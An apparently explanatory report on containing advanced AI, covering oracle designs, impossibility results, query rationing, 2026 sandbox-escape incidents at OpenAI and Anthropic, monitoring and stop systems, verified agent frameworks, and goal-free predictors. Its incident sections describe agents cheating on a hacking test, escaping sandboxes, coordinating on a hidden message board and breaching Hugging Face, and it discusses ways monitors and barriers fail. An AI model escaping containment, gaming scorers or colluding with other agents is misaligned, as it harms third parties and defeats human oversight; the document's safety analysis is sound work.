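| Which of eight drugs should we test first? | Yes | Yes, if somebody tests the drugs whenever the answer stays hidden |
| How many flu admissions will there be if nobody sees a forecast? | No, because people read its answer before the outcome | Yes |
| How many will there be once officials have seen the forecast? | Only as a choice among ranges, and the answer may change the result | No |
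| What is the best ten-page plan for ending the outbreak? | No | No, because nobody would carry out a hidden plan to see whether it worked |

Both designs rely on assumptions about the oracle's motives, and Armstrong's 2013 paper explains why those are large assumptions. Developers who train a system by rewarding it can't be sure what it has learned to pursue, and a system that learns from human approval also learns which responses win people over. If the oracle cared about what happens after it shuts down, the counterfactual design would no longer protect anyone. The low-bandwidth design would hold up better because its list of possible answers stays the same whatever the oracle wants. A patient oracle could still try to spread a message over many answers, though. Some researchers hope to avoid the problem of motives by using predictors that have no goals.

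### Why no program can detect every harmful program

People can use a low-bandwidth oracle without understanding it because they inspect its possible answers. They could instead inspect the AI itself with a program that predicts whether it will do harm, but Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no such program can work in every case.

Their proof rests on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run forever. If somebody had such a procedure, they could write a program that used it to predict whether the program itself would stop, and then did the opposite.

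Suppose a program called Harm could always determine correctly whether running a given program will harm people. For any program T and any input I, we can write a new program with two steps. It first runs T on I in isolation, so that this step cannot hurt anyone. It then does something harmful, such as opening the gates of a dam. The new program harms people if and only if T halts on I, so running Harm on it would reveal whether T halts. Since this works for every T and I, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

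For example, T might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. To classify the dam program correctly, Harm would have to settle the conjecture.

To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also have to assume that it can run any program on any input and can do at least one harmful thing. They call a machine containable if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. No algorithm can do this for every program.

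That definition requires blocking every harmful program and allowing every harmless one. The theorem does not rule out a guard who blocks every program he cannot prove harmless. He would never let a harmful program through, but the theorem implies that he would always block some harmless ones. How much usefulness this sacrifices depends on the kind of program he has to judge.

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk made a related objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The result is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers care about particular ones. No method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. Similarly, engineers have verified that an operating system does what its designers specified. An AI's makers could write it in a form that people can check, and design it not to run arbitrary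 programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues had considered this. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they think a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would have to be too general to verify. CSER replies that such problems are not arbitrary either, and that a machine that ran programs at random would hardly count as intelligent. CSER seems right about the mathematics, since the theorem doesn't show that a useful AI must be uncheckable. But today's agents routinely write and run new programs, and nobody can yet predict what a large neural network will do by inspecting it. CSER itself warns that a program can be predictable in principle and still have consequences that nobody foresees.

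The busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues use as an illustration, supports both sides. The problem is to find the simple machine with a given number of internal states that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general method can solve it for every number of states, and when they wrote, about 40 machines with five states were still unresolved. An online group of volunteers settled the five-state case in 2024 and used software to check the proof. People can therefore solve hard instances of a problem that has no general solution, but this one took decades and concerned machines far simpler than any AI.

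The theorem also doesn't apply to barriers that work without predicting what the program will do, such as a wall, a missing network cable, or a fixed list of eight answers. Engineers can prove facts about a small enclosing program that they could never prove about the AI inside it. They can also set a time limit, since they can switch a program off after an hour without knowing whether it would ever stop on its own. Such barriers are weakest where people let answers out, because the effect of an answer depends on what its readers do with it.

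### Using the system only a few times

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checks are possible, though at best each check would have a small chance of error. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) expects every form of confinement to fail eventually. He proposes using a powerful contained system only a limited number of times, and counts each use as a "tick".

In Turchin's example, an oracle with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a tragic error on each question could answer 1,000 questions with about a 90% chance of making no such error. A self-driving car needs to be far more reliable because it makes decisions every second. Turchin's ideal car would make less than one fatal mistake in over 3 billion seconds of driving. Curing a disease might take only a handful of answers, so people may be able to get much of the benefit of a superhuman system without making it nearly as reliable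 as the car.

He also suggests ways to use fewer ticks. People could keep the powerful system for problems that nothing weaker can solve. They could ask it once for the code of a narrow AI that searches for life-extending drugs, then run the narrow AI as often as they liked. That one answer would be much larger, because a useful program takes at least thousands of bits, and somebody would have to make sure that the program did nothing except search for drugs.

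Turchin would combine rationing with four layers of defence modelled on those of a nuclear plant. The makers would design the system to be safe, watch for the moment it turned against them, isolate it, and prepare ways to stop it if it got out. He thinks more than 50 separate measures would give them a fairly good chance of containing a human-level AI, but perhaps not a superintelligence. In his illustration, an oracle with an IQ of 100 could run a billion times and still be unable to take over the world, while one with an IQ of 1,000 would be unsafe to run even once. Rationing is useful somewhere between those two levels, but nobody knows where that range begins or ends.

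A 10% chance of a tragic error is also far too high if the error is irreversible. People who wanted to keep the total risk below 1% could ask only about 100 questions, and every full test of the oracle would use up one of them.

Rationing questions works only if the risk builds up with use. An oracle looking for a way out might need only one good opportunity, which could easily come within a limit of 100 questions. Short answers would help, because 100 answers of 3 bits come to 300 bits, about a sixth of a page of text. People would then have to decide in advance which 100 multiple-choice questions were worth asking.

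## How well has containment worked in practice?

The systems that developers tried to contain in 2026 were weaker than the oracles in the theoretical papers, but they had far more freedom. They were agents that could write and run programs, sometimes for days, and hundreds of copies worked in parallel. Developers kept them in sandboxes, some of which failed.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI tests its models' hacking ability to determine what safeguards they need. In one test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. In July 2026 OpenAI ran this test in sandboxes it had built to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had switched off the filters that stop its public models from hacking, to measure the models' full ability. The sandbox therefore had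 to provide the protection that several safeguards provide together in a public product.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), containment had been failing for weeks before the security response in July. An agent in training left a message for other agents on 12 May, and another reached the internet on 26 May. A team at OpenAI noticed such behaviour in late May, but the people who led the July response did not know about the agents' message board. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed a shared service. Engineers repaired and rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

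METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated what happened next. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained passwords to internal systems. They also used four of other people's accounts on other services and gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

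Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, 11 days after the agents had regained access to the internet, and the company connected the alert to the intrusion a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

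The agents' aim was oddly narrow. Greenblatt reports that within four hours they had found a general way to get ExploitGym's answers by cheating. They then worried that the automatic scorer would disqualify anyone who had cheated, and the most common reason they recorded for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so they gained nothing from attacking another company for several days.

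The investigators took no payment and worked from about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Their agreement covered only the agents' behaviour, so they did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or repairs. Outsiders have therefore confirmed much of what the agents did, but the explanation of why the barrier failed comes mainly from OpenAI.

### The training run of 20 September

After July, OpenAI cut its most advanced models off from the live internet during training and gave them stored copies of web pages so they could learn to browse without accessing real sites. On 20 September, one model got past this barrier through a configuration error and contacted an outside chatbot. Its internet access was limited, and it did little harm compared with July.

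Detection also went much better. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically, although the company had expected it to, and staff were unsure whether it should have. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that they shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

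OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days and set its best hacking agents to attack its own research systems. It had kept a few outside connections for purposes such as logging and authentication, and the agents found flaws in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. But according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily have used while hiding from the monitors. Both accounts can be true if there were several ways out and using any of them would have been easy to notice. In that case, containment depended on someone watching and being able to act.

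### Anthropic and the UK tests

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. Such evaluations need a barrier that confines practice attacks to practice targets. According to the news agency Anadolu, three models were involved, the evaluations dated back to April, and malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In October Anthropic began restricting its newest models' access to the live internet, about two weeks before OpenAI announced its own policy, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). Meta has also disclosed that its models reached real organisations during tests, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes.

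Companies disclose failures but seldom say how many runs had none. In one set of tests, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 14%, and an unsanctioned action is not necessarily an escape. Even so, a laboratory that did 20 such runs at a rate of 8% would have an 81% chance of seeing at least one unsanctioned action.

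Nobody outside the companies knows how complete the public record is. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested this allegation. OpenAI said in July that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack, which would be consistent with many smaller incidents.

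### Misconfiguration, unknown flaws and persistent agents

Misconfiguration means that someone set up a well-designed barrier wrongly, as in Anthropic's evaluations and OpenAI's September run. Better engineering can prevent most of these errors, because engineers know the right settings and software can check them before every run. But the September error came only two months after the Hugging Face attack, while OpenAI was working hard on this problem. Any change to a training environment can introduce a wrong setting, and an anonymous OpenAI security engineer quoted by InfoCom said that thousands of researchers build and alter these environments, which need access to many different tools.

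The July barrier had a different defect. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the sandbox relied on another company's software, which contained flaws that its maker didn't know about. Engineers can reduce the number of such flaws, but they can't tell how many remain. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) mentions a flaw in Linux, an operating system that many sandboxes depend on, that went undiscovered for nearly a decade. Removing a connection works better than strengthening it, because this also removes the flaws nobody has found. The drawback is that people usually had a reason for the connection.

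Neither kind of weakness does much harm until something exploits it. OpenAI's agents kept looking for another way to finish their task when the proper way failed. Before the incident, the company's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Barriers are much weaker against agents than against germs because agents can keep searching for a way through.

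Stronger containment does not reduce this persistence, which seems to come from training. OpenAI found that during a training run that helped produce the main model in the attack, agents increasingly cheated by probing their surroundings, and the training rewarded them for it. The company is now rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible, and training them to distrust instructions from other agents. In July, one agent noted in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face would be wrong, but it went ahead once another agent posted "GO". Some agents refused to take part.

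OpenAI also reports that a model could become more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when it ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses. These protections help less when many agents run together. Suppose that 1 agent in 100 would start an attack without them and 1 in 10,000 with them. The chance that at least one of 1,200 agents starts an attack then falls from nearly 100% to about 11%. In July the agents shared their discoveries, so a single agent that found a way out could help hundreds of others follow.

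### OpenAI's redesign

OpenAI set out its new approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. According to a summary by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, the company had concluded from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxes alone cannot restrain highly capable models. The strictest isolation applies to research, where models may not yet have finished their safety training. Models in internal deployment can access much more, including the company's code and messaging systems.

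OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Agents still get browsers and coding tools, but these connect to a stored copy of the web, and agents may communicate only with other agents that the company has approved. OpenAI says that training and most testing do not need the internet. If that is right, the restriction sacrifices little of the benefit. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that cutting off data centres would be practical. InfoCom reports him arguing that research teams would almost have to move into the buildings, and that the gain in safety might not justify the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI has instead isolated the models' working environments, which is less burdensome but leaves more connections to secure.

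OpenAI puts each agent inside a sandbox with few permissions, then a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one), then limits on network and cloud access. The company wants no single breach to be enough to reach the internet. Different kinds of barrier are less likely to fail from the same cause than copies of one kind, but the separation is not complete. OpenAI's own testing agents escaped from virtual machines and found a way for supposedly isolated agents to communicate through shared hardware. The company says it used these discoveries to strengthen its defences.

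OpenAI's monitoring has become much more intensive. Programs check the model's internal activity for suspicious patterns at every token it produces. Other AI systems then examine its reasoning and actions, and pass serious cases to people. Staff alerted to a likely serious violation have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't. The company estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

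OpenAI says that when it replayed the July records through its new monitors, they raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI also says that during its investigation it used hindsight to make its monitoring better at spotting the kinds of behaviour that occurred in July. If the replayed monitors had that advantage, the test shows that they can catch the same attack again, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would handle a new one.

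The company announced its stop system, Control Room, on 9 November. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works.

1. A researcher who starts a job gets an identification number for it. If the job uses agents, it must have an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
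3. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room refuses every later request from that job.
4. If Control Room itself fails, it refuses all requests.

The last rule resembles the control rods in many reactors, which drop into the core when the power fails. An agent that disabled the service would cut off its own output. The rule would not help if the service kept running but wrongly approved a job. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reported that the rule covered frontier research first, with other research to follow within days. It also reported that OpenAI keeps checking for models that run outside the system.

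OpenAI says that at most 35 seconds pass between a stop order and the end of the model's output. The delay exists because the system briefly stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. But the stop is the last step in a longer sequence, and earlier steps caused the trouble in July and September.

| Step | July | 20 September | OpenAI's rules since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising an alert | 11 days after agents regained internet access | Within 15 minutes of the breach | Within 30 minutes of a concern coming up (a target) |
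| Stopping the work | Began on the day of the alert | About 2.5 hours | Up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, then up to 35 seconds |

Control Room would have shortened the September incident by more than two hours if somebody had ordered a stop promptly. It would have made little difference in July, because for most of that time nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop. Even in 35 seconds, 700 agents that kept working until the cut-off would do nearly seven hours of work between them. Stopping a model's output also doesn't undo its earlier actions. A program that an agent had already started on somebody else's server would keep running, and stolen data would not be recovered.

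The 35-second figure, the replay result and the hundredfold improvement are all OpenAI's own claims. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the company has published no independent tests of Control Room. The company also has not disclosed how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms. On 16 November OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations study its models and safeguards. Their first assignments concern alignment and monitoring, and do not appear to include attacking the isolation layers or testing the stop system. Apollo Research, one of the four, will have six people inside the company for four months. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

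### Proving that a barrier holds

Testing can only show that a barrier has survived the attacks somebody tried. Moon and Varshney instead prove mathematically that one part of the barrier never carries out a forbidden action, whatever the AI model requests. That part is the ordinary software, called an agentic framework, that carries out the model's requests, such as a payment or an email. They call the method containment verification. The theorem about the program Harm does not rule out such a proof, because the proof does not have to predict what the AI will do.

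Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers up to $100 a day. The framework keeps a running total and approves any payment that leaves the total at $100 or less. A tester requests $40, then $60, then $1, and concludes that the limit works when the framework refuses the third payment. A proof has to cover every possible sequence of amounts, including negative ones. If the agent first requested a payment of minus $500, the framework would approve it and the total would fall to minus $500. The framework would then approve a real payment of $600, because that would bring the total back to only $100. The proof therefore fails until a programmer makes the framework reject negative amounts. Once the proof succeeds, it holds for any sequence of payment requests, even if a superintelligence makes them.

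Moon and Varshney write the safety rule as a condition on every step:

Π(s, a, e, s′)

Here s is the framework's state before the step, a is the AI's request, e is the effect on the outside world, and s′ is the state afterwards. In the example, s is the total so far, a is the requested payment, e is the money that leaves the account, and s′ is the new total. A refused request has no outside effect.

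The proof first shows that every step of a simplified model of the framework obeys the rule, for any sequence of requests. It then shows that the real program follows the model. The two start in matching states, and for every step the program can take, the model has a matching step that leaves them in matching states again. Finally, it shows that whenever the model's step is safe, the program's matching step is safe too, so the program never breaks the rule.

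Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework, and checked the result with Dafny, a programming language that can verify proofs. Writing such proofs by hand takes a lot of skilled work, so they had language models draft the rules and the proofs. A model could write a rule so weak that any program satisfies it. To guard against this, they limited what the models could see when writing the rules and added checks to reject any that were too weak.

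The guarantee holds only if people choose the right rule, Dafny works correctly, and the modelled effects match the real ones. The biggest assumption is that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified layer. The proof does not cover flaws in the operating system, the sandbox or the hardware, and OpenAI's agents got out in July through flaws in software around the sandbox. A verified framework would have stopped them only if it had also controlled those routes. Moon and Varshney recommend using the framework with a sandbox, so that each limits what the other misses.

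The method also covers an agent's actions but not their meaning. If an agent may send email only to approved addresses, the proof can guarantee that no message goes anywhere else. It can't guarantee that the messages are true or that they won't persuade an approved reader to do something harmful, which is how Armstrong expected a superintelligence to escape its box.

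## Would a system with no goals, or only modest ones, be safer?

A barrier has to withstand whatever the system behind it is trying to do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of theirs because they were trying so hard to finish a task. Some researchers would rather build a system that isn't trying to achieve anything, while others would let it pursue a goal, but only moderately.

### Tools and agents

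In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that studied the dangers of superintelligence. He thought it had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. His example, which *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, was Google Maps. The software scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then shows the driver the best one. She can ignore it or change the settings. Nothing rewards the program for getting her to follow the route, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick her.

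Karnofsky said that both kinds of program begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity. A tool AI then shows a person the result, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases. A person who saw both could reject the first. Karnofsky thought that a very intelligent tool would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent, and that people should expect advanced AI to take this form.

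Bostrom objected in *Superintelligence* that the calculation can be dangerous even if a person decides what to do with the result. Suppose one plan in a million achieves the stated aim by appalling means, and such plans score higher than any decent one. A program that considers 1,000 plans has a 0.1% chance of finding one, but a program that considers 10 million will almost certainly find one and rank it first. The pseudonymous writer Gwern adds in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the program's summary may leave out the drawback, and that people check less carefully as they come to trust a tool. The search could also do harm before anyone sees a result. A program that plans its own search might work out that more computing power would improve its answers, and take steps to get it. A route planner can't do this, but a system that writes and runs programs to answer questions might.

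Gwern's main argument is that agents will outcompete tools even if tools are safer. If a person who checks a trading program's decisions accounts for half the delay, no improvement to the program can make the whole process more than twice as fast. The better the program gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person. If an AI drafts a plan in one minute and a person takes an hour to check it, removing the check makes the process 61 times faster. People may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of computers, grandmasters once chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including clicking the wrong square.

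Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. A system that chooses its next experiment can learn more from 100 experiments than one that receives 100 results somebody else selected. An agent can also do everything a tool can by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

The market has so far supported the economic argument, since OpenAI and Anthropic both sell agents that write and run software for hours at a time. The argument about intelligence is weaker. It implies that the best agent is no worse than the best tool, but does not show how much better it is. Many of the "actions" on Gwern's list, such as choosing which parts of a document to focus on, happen inside the computation, so a tool could do them without gaining any power over the outside world.

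Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) questioned whether anyone needs a single general agent. He thought researchers had modelled superintelligence on an idealised human decision-maker, when AI development was producing something more like a collection of services. A drug company might use one system to predict which molecules bind to a protein, another to plan their manufacture and another to draft the trial protocol. Each would do its task and stop. Some services would develop new services, so AI could still speed up AI research, but people would choose what to build. Together the services could do whatever a general agent could, without any of them needing its own long-term plan.

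Drexler's collection of services would make loss of control less likely as long as the services stayed separate. The industry has instead built general models that translate, write programs and do research, so a flaw in one model affects every service that runs on it. Separate instances can also combine, as OpenAI's agents did when they built a message board to connect their sandboxes. Drexler's collection also includes agents, so a customer could still order one.

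### Scientist AI

Training a model only to predict does not guarantee that it will behave like a tool. Gwern notes that GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 to predict text, could convincingly imitate an agent. People with goals wrote much of its training text, so a model that predicts it well learns to write as if it had goals too.

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, wants to build a predictor that does not imitate people. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals, and the ability to act on the world. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and its only action would be to give probabilities. By their argument, removing the goals should be enough, but they also restrict its actions in case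 it is not.

The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. The world model gives each theory T a weight in light of the data D:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−L)

P(D | T) is the chance of seeing the data if the theory is true, and L is the length of the theory in bits. Each extra bit halves a theory's starting weight, so a more complicated theory must explain the data better to end up with the same weight. To answer a question, the inference machine averages all the theories' answers according to their weights.

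Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug will cause a serious reaction in a particular patient. Theory A is that the drug is safe for nearly everyone, which puts her risk at 0.1%. Theory B is that the drug is dangerous for people with a certain gene, which she has, so her risk is 30%. Theory B is 3 bits longer, so it starts with an eighth of A's weight, but it makes the observed data four times as likely. That leaves A with twice the weight of B, or 2/3 against 1/3. The answer is therefore

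(2/3 × 0.1%) + (1/3 × 30%) ≈ 10%

A system that adopted the most likely theory would have put her risk at 0.1%. Bengio and colleagues think ordinary training often produces this kind of overconfidence, because a network that settles on one good explanation scores as well as a network that keeps several.

Nobody can list every theory, so in practice a neural network would approximate the average. The world model could produce much of the network's training data. Go suggests why this might work. Its rules fit on a page, and although playing well takes a large network, that network can learn from games it plays against itself. To propose theories, Bengio and colleagues suggest generative flow networks, trained to suggest each theory about in proportion to its weight. Researchers have so far tried such methods only on short theories in particular fields.

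The system must also distinguish between what people say and what is true. If a website claims that a diet cures cancer, the data shows only that the website made the claim. Whether the claim is true is unobserved, and its probability depends on everything else in the data. An ordinary language model learns to continue the website's text, whereas Scientist AI would have to explain why somebody wrote it.

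Each properly posed question has only one correct probability, given the data and the starting weights, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader. Contradictory questions are an exception. The chance of rain given that today is both Monday and Tuesday works out to zero divided by zero, so any answer fits and the operators would have to reject the question. Real systems will also not be perfectly trained, but Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the answers closer to the correct ones, whereas they think it makes agents more dangerous.

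They propose three uses for the system. It could help scientists to form hypotheses and design experiments, help researchers to build a safer superintelligence, and check the actions of agents that other people build. As a check, or guardrail, it would work like this:

1. An agent proposes an action, such as giving the patient the drug.
2. Scientist AI estimates the chance that the action will cause a specified harm.
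3. If the chance is above a threshold, the software blocks the action.

With a threshold of 1%, the guardrail would block the prescription, because the averaged estimate is 10%. A guardrail that relied on theory A alone would have allowed it. The same averaging helps with vague rules. If an agent may not "damage" other people's computers, and there is a fair chance that this includes copying passwords, the guardrail can block the copying without settling what "damage" means.

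Bengio and colleagues say that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so somebody would have to build a predictor as strong as the leading agents and probably keep improving it at the same rate. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would adapt an existing frontier model, but the safer long-term version requires training from scratch. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) observes that most attempts at safety by design depart significantly from the standard method for training leading models or avoid neural networks altogether. Companies that have spent billions on the standard method would need a strong reason to switch.

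*AI and World Models* (2026) raises a more basic objection. If neural networks do both the theorising and the inference, nobody has a workable theory of either part, so nobody can prove general results about them. Knowing what a perfectly trained system would do gives little reassurance if nobody can tell how far the real system differs from it.

A theory that fits the data might also have a hidden goal built into it. Bengio and colleagues reply that a goal takes extra bits to describe. Just 10 extra bits would cut a theory's starting weight by a factor of 1,024, and an elaborate goal would need many more. This penalty counts against a theory that predicts no better than its rivals. But a theory can recover a factor of 1,024 by correctly predicting ten yes-or-no results to which its rivals give even odds, so the penalty would not remove a theory whose hidden goal came with better predictions.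 Bengio and colleagues accept that this danger needs more research.

### The disinterested predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls a predictor disinterested if it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. Because a real system will differ from a perfect one, the paper examines how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor by accident.

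Their predictor Q takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true. It keeps no memory between questions. Its target is Pₙ, the probabilities a perfect reasoner would reach from the same starting assumptions and n records. The records must separate observations from claims, as in the diet example. "Honest" here means close to Pₙ, so an honest predictor can still be wrong if the data is poor.

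The training process must also be consequence-invariant, meaning it never rewards or selects a predictor because of what happens after people see its answers. A developer who released two versions and kept the one with happier customers would break this rule. The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences. If an earlier forecast affected the world, developers may include the result in later training data, but only as another fact to explain.

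Under the formal definition, if we swap possible futures that the starting assumptions treat as equally likely, a consequence-invariant process must treat the swapped versions alike. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a counter that starts at 0 and moves one place left or right at each step, with odds influenced by the published forecast. A scheming predictor could hold the counter at +5 by forecasting "right" whenever it was below 5 and "left" whenever it was above. The definition rules this out because left and right are interchangeable at the start. A predictor that pushes right from +3 would have to push left from −3, which moves the counter away from +5. But a predictor that always pushed towards 0 would satisfy the definition, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection therefore covers only goals that some such swap would change.

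A guardrail then compares the risk of releasing each answer with the risk of withholding it. It measures risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). If releasing an answer would raise the chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the log-odds would rise by about 0.69, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.5 would withhold the answer. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail for the whole period of use would raise the log-odds of the disaster by more than a second limit that people choose.

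The main theorem limits the chance that training produces such a predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

All possible predictors are sorted into bands by their distance from the target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of a band. After training, the dangerous share of every band is at most C × R, so the share over all bands cannot be higher than that. If R is 1 in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in a million.

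The theorem's usefulness therefore depends on how strong the case is that C and R are small, and the wider safety argument needs further conditions.

| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Dangerous predictors are rare among equally accurate ones (small R) | One blind spot causes many harmful errors at once |
| Training does not favour them much (small C) | Something that training rewards happens to go with danger |
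| A perfectly honest predictor would be safe behind the guardrail | Many answers, each acceptable alone, add up to a disaster |
| The data and starting assumptions are neutral | Somebody selects the data to steer the answers |

Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because the disasters they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users, or 10,000 in all, for those users to be seriously harmed. If 1 predictor in 100 would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 1 in 10^20,000.

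That figure depends almost entirely on the independence assumption. Suppose that 1 predictor in 10,000 underrates any psychological harm that builds up slowly. That predictor would make all the errors, so R would be at least 1 in 10,000. In the same way, a single flood can disable every pump in a nuclear plant. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also accept that dangerous predictors might not be rare if training barely penalised the errors that lead to harm.

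Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors among networks with similar scores. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would be much weaker evidence for that claim. The paper also gives a weaker result that doesn't require C to be small. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches Pₙ, so it becomes as safe as Pₙ would be. This result doesn't show how dangerous the predictor might be with less computing power.

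The argument also does not cover harm that needs only one bad answer, errors caused by too little data or computing power, or deliberate misuse. It applies to a single predictor and does not show that several would be safe together. Even so, it improves on the 2025 proposal because critics can now challenge specific quantities.

### Forecasts, loops and attackers

Navigation software, Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool, changes the traffic it predicts. Gwern points out that drivers act on its directions, and critics have blamed such apps for making some areas more congested. A more powerful predictor would have the same problem on a larger scale.

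Suppose a forecaster publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If the forecast is below 20%, depositors stay calm and the real chance is 5%. If it is 20% or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the real chance is 95%. Forecasts of 5% and 95% would both be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to publish. A predictor with a hidden goal could use this freedom to make the bank's failure likely or unlikely.

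In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, as the counterfactual oracle does. The 2026 paper also trains the predictor to estimate the effects of publishing a forecast. If q is the published figure, it should satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

where "do" means that somebody actually publishes the figure. In the bank example, 5% and 95% both satisfy this. Ordinary software outside the predictor then chooses between them by written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the less harmful outcome, so it would publish 5%. This prevents the predictor from making the choice but gives considerable power to whoever writes the rules.

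Sometimes a forecast changes the outcome in a way that makes every possible figure wrong. Suppose that a forecast of a traffic jam at 50% or above persuades drivers to stay away, which cuts the chance of a jam to 10%, while a lower forecast brings them out and raises it to 90%. Any forecast will then be wrong by at least 40 percentage points. Bengio and colleagues would have the software choose a figure that comes as close as possible.

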